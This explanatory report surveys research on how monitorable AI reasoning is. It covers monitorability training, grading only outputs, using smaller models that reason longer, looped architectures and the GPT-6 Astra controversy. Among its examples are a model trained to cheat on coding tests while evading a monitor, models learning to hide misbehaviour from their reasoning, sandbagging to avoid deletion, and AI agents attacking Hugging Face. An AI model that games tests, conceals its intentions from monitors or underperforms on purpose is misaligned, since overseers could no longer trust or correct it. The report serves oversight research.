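Accuracy hardly changed, apart from a small rise on AIME that could be due to chance. Reasoning became longer, by 44% on GPQA, 34% on MMLU-Pro and 26% on AIME. Since accuracy on GPQA was about the same, the longer reasoning there amounts to a performance tax of roughly 44% by Leike's measure. The gains in score look tiny, partly because the scores were already close to the maximum of 4, but on GPQA training closed about a quarter of the remaining distance. With the tighter limit, reasoning on GPQA grew by only 9%, and the gain was about half as large.

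The method gave a better trade-off on the model trained with a length penalty for 200 steps. It recovered 56% of the monitorability that model had lost on GPQA and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. Accuracy rose from 44.3% to 46.6%, still below the original 50.4%.

Monitorability training had its largest effects on a model that had learned to conceal cheating. Anwar and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the visible tests in programming problems while evading a monitor. It cheated in 86% of its attempts, writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After monitorability training, the model cheated in 27% of attempts and solved 49% of the problems properly, up from 11%. The monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest attempts. By these rates, g-mean² rose from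 about 0.01 to 0.36. Much of the improvement came from the model writing different reasoning that led to correct code, and less came from it confessing to the same cheating. When the researchers left out the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught more cheating but flagged 20% of honest attempts, and the model solved only 21% of problems.

Longer reasoning may be hard to avoid. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the average chain of thought of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, grew from 33 sentences to 61 after 50 steps of the training, and to 109 after 100 steps. Anwar and colleagues chose step 50 for their analysis after seeing this growth. The share of responses in which some stretch of reasoning clearly shifted the answer rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error, so the model wrote far more on this task without clearly relying more on what it wrote. The researchers also leave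 open whether the gains would last through further training or appear in stronger models that had become hard to monitor without being deliberately damaged.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

The most widely recommended safeguard is to grade a model's outputs and never reward or punish the content of its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that penalizing a model for thoughts about misbehaving can teach it to hide those thoughts and still misbehave.

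Grading only the outputs reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways it can still teach a model to obscure its reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper offers a remedy for each problem and reports that at least one measure improved and none got worse. Korbak and colleagues describe a slower route, in which developers read the reasoning to find flaws in their training tasks, fix them and train again. This may select for models whose reasoning doesn't reveal such flaws.

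Developers don't always leave reasoning ungraded. DeepSeek graded only R1's final summary when training it to be helpful, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but graded the reasoning as well when training it to be harmless. Developers have also exposed reasoning to grading by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after an earlier, similar error. The exposure doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything, but it suggests that leaving reasoning ungraded takes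 engineering effort as well as a policy.

Developers who don't grade a model's reasoning during training give up a direct way to correct how it thinks, such as rewarding valid steps or discouraging offensive content. Korbak and colleagues think that grading the reasoning might also make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. They call a large improvement in alignment "plausible, though far from clear", and would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for one. They decline to recommend that developers show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but developers would then be under pressure to make the text look respectable.

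No experiment appears to have measured how much capability is lost by leaving the reasoning ungraded. The closest evidence comes from step-level rewards in mathematics, which raised accuracy with some graders and lowered it with others. The effects of the other choices have been measured, though on only a few models. Keeping the language consistent slightly lowered coding performance, dropping a strong length penalty doubled or tripled the number of tokens used, and monitorability training increased token use on standard tests by up to 44%. So far, only arguments support the claim that leaving reasoning ungraded holds back capability or alignment.

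## Replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer

Longer reasoning uses more tokens, but a small model needs less compute to generate each one. A developer can therefore often reach the same accuracy with either a large model that reasons briefly or a small one that reasons at length. The small model writes down more of its work, so it may be easier to monitor. OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the December 2025 study that introduced its monitorability evaluations. It used the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by switching to the smaller model.

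### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's 13 evaluations run in 24 test environments, because some have several versions. *Intervention* evaluations change something in the model's input and test whether a monitor can detect its influence. In one health test, the patient suggests a diagnosis, and the monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that this opinion affected the model's answer. *Process* evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Human experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

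In *outcome-property* evaluations, the result of the task reveals the behaviour. In Flaky Tools, for example, the tools the model needs are unavailable, and the monitor has to predict whether the model will disclose this or present unverified work as finished.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also generally made a model easier to monitor. The clearest weakness OpenAI found was very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect sycophancy in a model's reasoning.

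### Size against reasoning effort

To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, with deeper and wider models at higher compute. It then trained each one with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and competitive programming problems from Codeforces. It measured monitorability as g-mean² on the evaluation suite, using a monitor that could read everything the model wrote.

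OpenAI plotted a curve of monitorability against capability for each model and compared the curves at equal capability. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could match the capability of a larger model at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute.

The developer could instead spend the extra compute on letting the large model reason for longer. This is the fairer comparison, because longer reasoning would usually make the large model both more capable and easier to monitor. According to OpenAI, the smaller model is still far more monitorable for the same compute, though slightly less capable. The monitorability tax is therefore extra compute if the baseline is the large model at low effort, and slightly lower capability if the baseline is the large model with the same compute budget.

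OpenAI's summary describes the size of this trade only in words, so the table uses made-up numbers to show how the calculation works. The table assumes the large model has ten times as many parameters as the small one and that compute per token is proportional to parameter count.

| Choice | Tokens written | Relative compute | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 1,000 | 1 | 60% | 0.55 |
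| Large model, more effort | 2,000 | 2 | 63% | 0.60 |
| Small model, high effort | 20,000 | 2 | 60% | 0.75 |

The small model writes 20 times as many tokens as the large model does at low effort and uses a tenth of the compute per token, so it uses twice the compute for the same accuracy. By Leike's measure, this is a performance tax of 100%. If the monitor correctly clears 95% of the cases without the property, the rise in g-mean² from 0.55 to 0.75 means it catches about 79 of every 100 cases with the property instead of 58. Compared with running the large model with the same compute, using the small model lowers accuracy by 3 points and lets the monitor catch about 16 more of every 100 cases with the property.

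OpenAI left response time out of its comparison. A model writes its tokens one after another, so even if the small model in the example wrote four times as fast as the large one, its 20,000 tokens would take five times as long as the large model's 1,000. That might not matter for an overnight programming job, but it could make the small model too slow for a live conversation.

The table also leaves out the compute a monitor needs to read the longer reasoning. A monitor the size of the small model would use about as much compute to read the 20,000 tokens as the small model used to write them. A monitor the size of the large model would use about ten times as much. OpenAI found that larger and more capable models are generally better monitors, so a developer who wants the best monitoring could use more compute to read the reasoning than to produce it. Reading is still faster than writing, because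 a model can process many tokens of existing text at once. A developer could reduce the total compute by monitoring only a sample of responses.

### Why a smaller model might reveal more

OpenAI had reasons to expect that a larger model's chain of thought could be either more or less informative than a smaller one's. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen in its activations without appearing in the text. But a smaller model may be worse at using a chain of thought, which could make its text less informative.

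*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) suggests that how model size affects reliance on written reasoning depends on how hard the task is for the model. The study gave models of up to 14 billion parameters problems that need a known number of sequential steps, then altered the models' written steps to see whether their answers changed to match. None of the models could solve problems with four or more steps internally, and on these the larger models followed the altered steps more consistently. On two-step problems, larger models were better at answering without any written reasoning, so the paper predicts that reliance on short chains will eventually fall as models grow.

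This would help to explain OpenAI's result. A large model at low effort may solve many problems without writing out every step, while a small model has to write the steps down. This explanation also suggests that switching to a small model would help less on tasks hard enough to make the large one write out its steps too. However, relying on written steps does not make a model fully monitorable, because it can depend on every step of a derivation and still leave out the hint that made it choose that derivation.

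The evidence for the trade is limited. OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, so it can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs. The "medium" model was noticeably off the trend. OpenAI also measured capability on the same kinds of task it used in training. If small models perform worse on unfamiliar tasks, a small model that matches a larger one on mathematics and code may still do worse in use.

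The full study used only OpenAI models as monitors. A monitor from another developer might interpret the reasoning less accurately, particularly if models from the same company phrase their reasoning in similar ways. The suite included other companies' models as agents (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model), but the size comparison used only OpenAI models.

### Comparing models at similar lengths

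Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so a comparison of two models' monitorability can depend on how much each one writes. Suppose model A scores 0.60 when it writes 2,000 tokens and 0.75 when it writes 8,000, while model B scores 0.65 and 0.80 at the same lengths. B is easier to monitor at either length, but a test that compared A at 8,000 tokens with B at 2,000 would score A higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

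Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models at similar output lengths. Beam is an open-weight model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion for each token. Reflection compared it with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size that also exposes its full chain of thought, on the evaluations that OpenAI released publicly. It ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort and used one frontier model to monitor every run.

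| What the monitor has to detect | Result at similar lengths |
|---|---|
| The steps the model took to solve a problem | About equal |
| Use of a planted answer in encoded form | About equal |
| Use of a planted answer as a shortcut | Beam higher, but with wide margins of error |
| Use of an answer because an authority figure is said to endorse it | Beam about 0.90, GLM-5.3-Flash 0.5 to 0.6 |
| A moral judgement changed to agree with the user | Both low |
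| Deliberate wrong answers to hide an ability | Beam high, no score for GLM-5.3-Flash |

The largest difference is in deference to authority. The two models wrote similar amounts, so length alone can't explain Beam's higher score. Models of similar size can therefore differ greatly in how readily they reveal an influence, and the smallest one isn't necessarily the best choice for monitorability. Both models' low scores on moral judgements agree with OpenAI's result on Scruples.

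The test checks whether a model answers questions wrongly to conceal what it knows after reading that advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion. GLM-5.3-Flash did this too rarely to measure, so its missing score is not evidence of poor monitorability. Reflection followed Guan and colleagues in scoring only questions where the warning had a clear effect, meaning that the rates of wrong answers in 18 responses with the warning and 18 without it differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. A rise from 3 wrong answers to 9 would meet this threshold, but a rise from 4 to 8 wouldn't.

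Engels and colleagues also had to compare reasoning of different lengths when they ran the released evaluations on DiffusionGemma and the ordinary Gemma model. DiffusionGemma reasoned more briefly on every evaluation, yet its monitorability was similar. Shorter reasoning would normally have lowered its scores, so a comparison at equal length might have favoured it. They also note that DiffusionGemma usually wrote several blocks of text in sequence, so its reasoning was partly sequential, like an ordinary model's.

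To measure the monitorability tax and decide which model to deploy, however, a developer needs to compare models at equal capability or equal compute, not equal length. A small model becomes easier to monitor partly because it writes more, and matching lengths would remove the benefit the developer wants. Equal-length comparisons are suited to testing whether one model's writing is more informative than another's.

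### Monitorability during frontier training

Switching to a smaller model would help little if further reinforcement learning made every model's reasoning uninformative. Besides length limits and indirect pressure from graded outputs, OpenAI names random noise in training as a possible cause, since it could make the written reasoning drift even if nothing rewards the change.

OpenAI measured monitorability at intervals during the frontier training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in training and then changed little, apart from a temporary dip midway through one run. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar early rise and plateau in much smaller models.

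Comparisons between finished models show a less consistent pattern than the two training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, rates it somewhat lower in average monitorability than GPT-5 Thinking but slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking. Most of the substantial declines came from two groups of tests, one on scheming and one on the use of stored memories. GPT-5.4's reasoning was much shorter in those two groups but only slightly shorter across the whole suite.

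After reading the individual cases, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline probably came from flaws in the tests. In the memory test, the model often mentioned a planted hint and appeared to use it, and the monitor flagged this. The grader counted the flag as a false alarm because it detected no effect on the final answer. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model sometimes overstated its use of the hint. It dropped both evaluations from later system cards until it could correct them.

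OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had similar average monitorability but differed greatly on individual tests. Sol was less monitorable on Scruples because it often reasoned about the moral question without mentioning that the user's suggestion had influenced it. It also wrote less, and the gap narrowed substantially but did not close when OpenAI compared responses of similar length. Sol was much more monitorable on a test of whether a coding agent damages a user's files, because it described planned deletions more explicitly. This gave a monitor more to detect even if the behaviour was no more common.

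GPT-6 Astra's decline is the exception to this fairly stable record. The Stack quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as finding that Astra's scores were significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decline.

### When no smaller model is good enough

A developer can make the switch only if some smaller model is capable enough for the task. In the made-up example, the small model's accuracy might level off at 70% however long it reasons, while the large model reaches 80% at high effort. The developer could then gain monitorability by using more compute on the small model, but only for accuracy targets up to 70%. For a higher target, the developer has to accept lower capability or use the large model. When a company has just trained the most capable model available, there may be no smaller model that can match it at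 any effort.

Switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer is most useful where the large model runs at low effort, because its reasoning is shortest there. Tasks that need the largest model at its highest effort will at least produce a long chain of thought. But these tasks probably include the ones where a failure would do the most harm, and a long chain of thought can still omit the relevant reasoning.

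The GPT-5.6 family gives a rough idea of how much capability a developer near the frontier would lose by switching to a smaller model. OpenAI reports that on HealthBench Professional, which tests models on work that clinicians might give them, the flagship Sol scored 60.5, the smaller Terra 57.7 and the cheapest model, Luna, 55.7, after adjusting for answer length. Their predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 51.8. A developer who chose Terra over Sol would therefore lose 2.8 points on this benchmark but still score higher than with GPT-5.5. The loss might be much larger on tasks that only Sol can do.

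OpenAI reported monitorability scores for Sol but not for Terra, so it is unknown what a developer would gain in return. OpenAI also tested how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, an ability that could help a model hide its intentions. Sol did better than earlier models, although it succeeded only 1.3% of the time when its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long. Terra scored about as low as earlier models.

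As small models improve, they can do work that once needed the largest one. A developer who insisted on using a more monitorable small model would therefore have to wait for each new capability instead of giving it up permanently. The length of the wait would depend on how quickly small models catch up, which results from a single model family can't show.

If no smaller model can replace the large one, a developer can improve monitorability in other ways. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint or done anything suspicious, and gave the monitor the reasoning they produced in response. This generally improved monitoring of o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking, especially when they had first reasoned at low effort. Repeating the questions helped further. Monitoring improved less when the monitor saw only the models' replies to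 the questions and not their reasoning, which suggests that the models revealed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user.

Follow-up questions leave the original answer unchanged, so they don't reduce accuracy. They also add computation only when somebody asks them. If a developer asks a follow-up about 5% of responses, and each follow-up takes as much compute as the original response, total inference compute rises by about 5%. OpenAI tried only a few forms of question and calls the results preliminary.

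A developer can also let the monitor reason for longer. In OpenAI's tests, this improved detection, and the extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. The agent keeps its full capability, but the monitor can find only what the agent has written or done.

Even where a suitable smaller model exists, a company may not want to pay for the extra compute. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes this as a coordination problem. Most frontier developers appear to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to bear the cost without assurance that its competitors will do the same. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish a common set of measurements, which would provide some of that assurance and make a decline in monitorability damaging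 to a company's reputation. They point out that OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging its reduced monitorability, so concern for reputation may not be enough.

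## Reasoning that stays inside the network

A small model that reasons at length is easier to monitor because it does much of its work in text. A developer could instead let a model carry long computations forward in its internal numbers, which researchers call latent reasoning. Requiring readable reasoning uses extra compute only if latent reasoning can reach the same performance with less.

### Why text is a narrow channel

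A model writes each token by picking one item from a fixed vocabulary. A choice among 32,000 equally likely tokens carries about 15 bits of information. Tokens in real text carry much less, because most of the text is predictable. A typical small model in *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, has a loss of 1.94, so the average token carries about 2.8 bits that the model could not predict.

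The internal state behind each token is far larger than the token itself. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, it is a list of 2,048 16-bit numbers. That is about 33,000 bits, more than 2,000 times the most a token can carry. The model surely doesn't use all that precision, so the ratio exaggerates what is lost. Still, a token can record only a small part of what the network computes. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this a long-acknowledged bottleneck. "Neuralese" is the informal name for internal states that a model reasons in directly.

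Attention, as well as text, links one token to the next, because each layer can use numbers that the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. But this information only moves up through the layers, so a finished result that needs more work has to return to the bottom as text, which is a narrower channel.

### Why written reasoning adds steps

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model's depth is the amount of sequential computation it can do before it writes a token. *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives a guess of about 100 layers for leading models. Suppose a problem requires applying a rule to a number 300 times in a row, and each layer can apply the rule once. A 100-layer network can't finish in one pass, and making it wider wouldn't help, because each application needs the result of the one before.

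A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. It applies the rule 100 times, writes the result, reads it back and continues. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from 100, one per layer, to about 100,000.

Written reasoning therefore gives a model extra steps, but the text carries little information from one step to the next. A latent method can carry more information between steps, add steps without writing anything, or do both.

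### Sending the internal state back

Researchers at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in 2024. Normally, a model converts its final internal state into a probability for every token, picks one, and looks up the list of numbers that represents this token at the first layer. Coconut skips the picking and the lookup:

1. The model reads the question in the ordinary way.
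2. A special marker switches it to latent mode. The final internal state, which has the same length as a token's list of numbers, goes straight back into the first layer as the next input.
3. This repeats for a set number of steps.
4. A second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

A written token commits the model to one option, while an internal state can keep several open. This should help on problems that require a search through alternatives. With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut solved 97% of a set of logic puzzles designed to require such a search, compared with about 78% for the same model trained to reason in writing. On grade-school mathematics, however, readable reasoning was more accurate, scoring about 43% compared with about 34% for Coconut.

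Coconut is awkward to train. No dataset shows what a good internal state looks like, so training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with latent ones a few at a time, beginning with the first. Training is also slow because each latent state must be computed after the one before it. A transformer can process all the tokens of a written solution at once, since they are all available in advance. Reinforcement learning is another problem because it needs varied attempts at the same question to compare. Picking tokens at random provides this variety, but the same internal state always leads to the same next one.

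### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth adds computation steps before each token instead of replacing tokens. Jonas Geiping and colleagues scaled up this design in 2025 with Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. *SMELT* describes its layout: two layers prepare the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction. Before each pass, the model combines the block's last output with the prepared input, which keeps information from the original text available. With 32 passes, Huginn executes 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers but stores only eight.

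A looped transformer still produces ordinary tokens and can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation between one token and the next, where nobody can read it.

Looped models have done well against standard ones of the same size, but this comparison favours them. A 12-layer model that runs its layers twice stores half as many weights as a 24-layer model, yet it does about as much computation per token. A fair test has to hold compute equal. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to Huginn and argues that it should be compared with a standard model with 112 billion parameters, 32 times its size. That multiple is too high, because only Huginn's middle block repeats and the number of executed layers rises from 8 to 132, or 16.5-fold.

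### Standard networks without experts

In a dense model, every token uses every weight, and here looping loses. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models that ran their middle block once, twice, four or eight times. The looped models had fewer layers in that block, so every model executed 20 layers and did about the same work per token. Schwethelm and colleagues then fitted a scaling law in which a looped model performs like a standard one with this many parameters:

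effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of weights the model uses once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, four passes through one block would be as good as four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra passes would add nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53, so four passes are worth about 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like a standard model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

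The gap didn't close with scale. Schwethelm and colleagues trained another pair of models with about 20 times the compute of their largest earlier runs. The model with four passes had a loss 0.061 higher than the standard model's, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 from the smaller experiments. Since loss falls more slowly as compute grows, closing a gap of constant size takes an ever larger multiple of compute.

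Connecting the loop's passes through two parallel streams of numbers instead of one narrowed the gap. It raised φ to 0.65, and a model with two passes then matched or beat the standard model at some budgets. This comparison is less fair, though, because the standard model didn't get the same change.

Looping may also have benefits other than lower loss. *SMELT* reports that an earlier study by Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models predicted text worse than standard ones at equal compute but did disproportionately well at reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematics word problems or simple reasoning tasks, possibly because their models were too small to show one.

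### Mixture-of-experts models

Looping works better in mixture-of-experts models. On a second pass through the same layer, the router can send a token to different experts, so some of the weights applied to it are new. Designers can also add experts to make up for the weights lost by reusing layers, without increasing the computation per token.

*SMELT* makes the most careful comparison so far. It nearly equalizes computation per token, total parameters, and the memory a model needs to keep track of its context. In one pair, the standard model has 12 layers, each with 192 experts and a width of 1,280 numbers. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, so it executes 18. Its designers cut the width to 1,056 to offset the extra computation, then raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to restore the lost parameters. The looped model still uses about 3% more computation per token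 and has 0.4% more parameters.

The study trained such pairs at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, on identical text. The looped model had the lower loss at every size. Separate scaling laws for the two designs give the share of training compute that looping saves at equal loss. The last column of the table converts this share into the multiple of training compute a developer would need to reach the same loss without looping.

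| Training compute (operations) | Saving from looping | Multiplier without looping |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 6.8–10.0% | 1.07–1.11 |
| 10^21 | 14.7–18.0% | 1.17–1.22 |
| 10^22 (extrapolated) | 19.6–23.5% | 1.24–1.31 |

The ranges cover models with different proportions of inactive experts. The saving grows with compute because the looped models improve slightly faster, with a fitted exponent of 0.250 compared with 0.237. The largest measured multiplier, 1.22, is far below the 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers. It corresponds to a delay of about six weeks if compute grows fivefold a year.

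Two passes through the loop worked best. With three or four, the model had to be narrower to stay within the same budget, and its loss rose again. The measured gain therefore comes from running 50% more layers, a small amount of hidden computation. These experiments give developers no reason to run the loop dozens of times.

Gao and colleagues, at IQuest Research, also settled on two passes. They compared Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, with a standard 30-billion-parameter model trained for the same amount of time. Loopie was behind at first but overtook the standard model after about 600 billion of the 800 billion training tokens. It did roughly 1.4 times as many operations in the same time, because a model with fewer stored layers needs less memory in training and can process larger batches. This saves money for a developer who pays for chips by the hour, but part of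 the gain comes from using the hardware better, not from reasoning better.

### A gain that levels off

More passes can't replace parameters indefinitely. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, trained models at Meta with one to eight passes and fitted a law in which the benefit has a ceiling:

gain from looping = κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

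R is the number of passes, N_loop is the size of the repeated block, κ₁ sets the ceiling, and κ₂ sets how many passes it takes to get close to that ceiling. If both constants are 2, as an illustration, the second pass is worth 0.79 of a new block, the third is worth another 0.48, and all the added passes together are never worth more than 2 new blocks. Adding experts raises the ceiling. Chen and colleagues fitted this law and a power law like Schwethelm and colleagues' on up to eight passes, then used both to predict the loss of dense models with 16 passes. The error was 0.009 for this law and 0.031 for the power law.

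They then trained a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters and a standard one with 2.9 billion, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows their scores on BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and GSM8K, and their average scores across 14 benchmarks. It gives the compute needed to run each model relative to the standard model.

| Model | Passes | Compute to run | BBH | GSM8K | Average |
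|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2.9 billion | 1 | 1.0 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 50.2 |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 1 | 0.4 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 36.6 |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 2 | 0.8 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 3 | 1.1 | 30.1 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Looped, 1.3 billion | 5 | 1.8 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 |

The looped model matches a model twice its size on reasoning, but it needs more computation per answer and does worse on factual questions. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, it scored 27.0 with five passes, while the standard model scored 39.8. The looped model was also trained on about half as much text. This kind of looping saves memory, which matters on a phone, more than it saves computation.

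### The claim of 50% to 90%

Kahn (2026) writes in the *Fortune* article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that studies have shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but doesn't name the studies. Among the comparisons that hold compute or training time equal, the largest measured saving is *SMELT*'s 18%.

The savings of 50% to 90% may refer to stored weights, where they are easy to get. A model that runs all its layers twice stores half as many weights as a standard model that executes the same number of layers, and one that runs them ten times stores a tenth, but all three do about the same amount of computation per token. *SMELT* points out that Huginn and Ouro, another well-known looped model, were matched to their rivals only in number of stored parameters, while their compute grew with every pass. With three passes,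 the looped model in *LoopMTP* (2026) takes 2.49 times as much compute to train and run as a standard model of the same size, and with nine it takes 7.05 times as much.

### Whether the advantage grows with size

For mixture-of-experts models, the evidence suggests that the benefit grows with scale. *SMELT*'s saving rises from about 8% to about 16% over a tenfold increase in compute. Gao and colleagues found that Loopie's design kept its lead as they scaled the standard model from 0.15 billion to 1 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues fitted a law that predicts that the best number of passes rises with the training budget but falls with model size.

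None of these experiments reaches the scale of a leading model. *SMELT*'s largest run used about 2 × 10^21 operations, and the paper warns that predictions for a budget such as 10^25 would need training runs at that scale. Even at 10^22, the 95% interval for the saving from its sparsest models runs from zero to 51%. Each of its models was trained only once, on ByteDance's private data. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes the controlled comparisons as mixed, and *UpLoop* (2026) notes that only sparse mixtures of experts have shown gains at equal compute. The newest comparison, *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), finds that layers with their own weights generally beat repeated ones when training compute is the limit and there is room to store more parameters. A design with two passes came close, and one with four did worse.

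All of these comparisons also tested models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning taught them to reason at length. A looped model might need to write less to solve a hard problem, which would save compute when it is used and leave less for a monitor to read. Nobody appears to have measured that saving at equal compute.

### Difficulties in training and use

Training a looped network normally requires tracing errors back through every pass, which takes time and memory. A common shortcut traces them through only the last few passes. When Schwethelm and colleagues used it, training took about 30% less compute per token, so the models could train on more text and reached a lower loss. But φ dropped from 0.45 to 0.38, which means each pass had become less useful, and the loss alone would not have shown this.

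Loops also slow a model down, because each pass has to wait for the one before. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a fully looped model with R passes takes R times as long to respond and needs R times as much memory for its context. Loops also make training harder on large systems, which spread a model's layers over many chips, because the output of the last chip has to go back to the first. Loopie avoids this by running each layer twice in a row before moving on to the next.

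Developers can't easily add loops to a finished model or remove them from one. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) concludes that looping is worthwhile when a model learns it with a lot of compute and data. It cites a study in which existing Qwen3 models, retrained to use a fixed number of passes, did worse than alternatives that took the same compute to run, though letting the number of passes vary helped. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, cutting the passes from five to one lowered the average score from 46.9 to 36.6. A company that trains a looped model and later finds it too hard to monitor would probably have to train another one.

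### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. According to Kahn, only part of the model uses this design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth so that Astra's reasoning stays legible. He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more detail about the architecture later.

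A factor of two is modest. It is close to the 1.5-fold increase in executed layers that worked best in *SMELT*, and far below the 28.6-fold increase in unreadable sequential computation that Engels and colleagues calculated for DiffusionGemma on the most pessimistic reading of its internal states. OpenAI hasn't published the depth of either model, so outsiders can't check the figure.

Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessors. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* reports that OpenAI's Tomek Korbak attributes this to greater intelligence and not to the architecture. Testing that explanation would require comparing Astra with a version trained without loops, and OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

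Some early reactions were severe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said the news might be the worst development for AI safety to date. He had led an investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and said that not having the agents' chains of thought would have greatly undermined the investigation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

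### The dispute over precedent

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about how competitors would respond now that OpenAI has used loops in a flagship model. Competitors may copy the technique and extend it until no readable reasoning is left. Redwood Research's Buck Shlegeris warned that OpenAI could itself greatly increase the number of passes, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report. Mynet also repeats The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique.

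The matched experiments give some reason to doubt that training compute would drive such a slide. Two passes beat four, and the gain from further passes levels off. If the same holds at the frontier, a company that stops at two loses little. But those experiments trained models to predict text, and extra passes that don't help there might still help on problems that need long reasoning. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide reasoning. Kahn notes that a model is harder to copy when competitors can't train on its chain of thought.

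Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the whole approach, arguing that readable reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and that the industry shouldn't treat it as a principle. His critics replied that its eventual failure doesn't justify damaging it before anyone has a replacement.

### Proposals for a standard

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, which he said would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Korbak has said he would like the leading companies to commit never to train a frontier model whose reasoning can't be monitored. Dean Ball of OpenAI called for laws that would let independent experts examine architectural decisions and report on them publicly.

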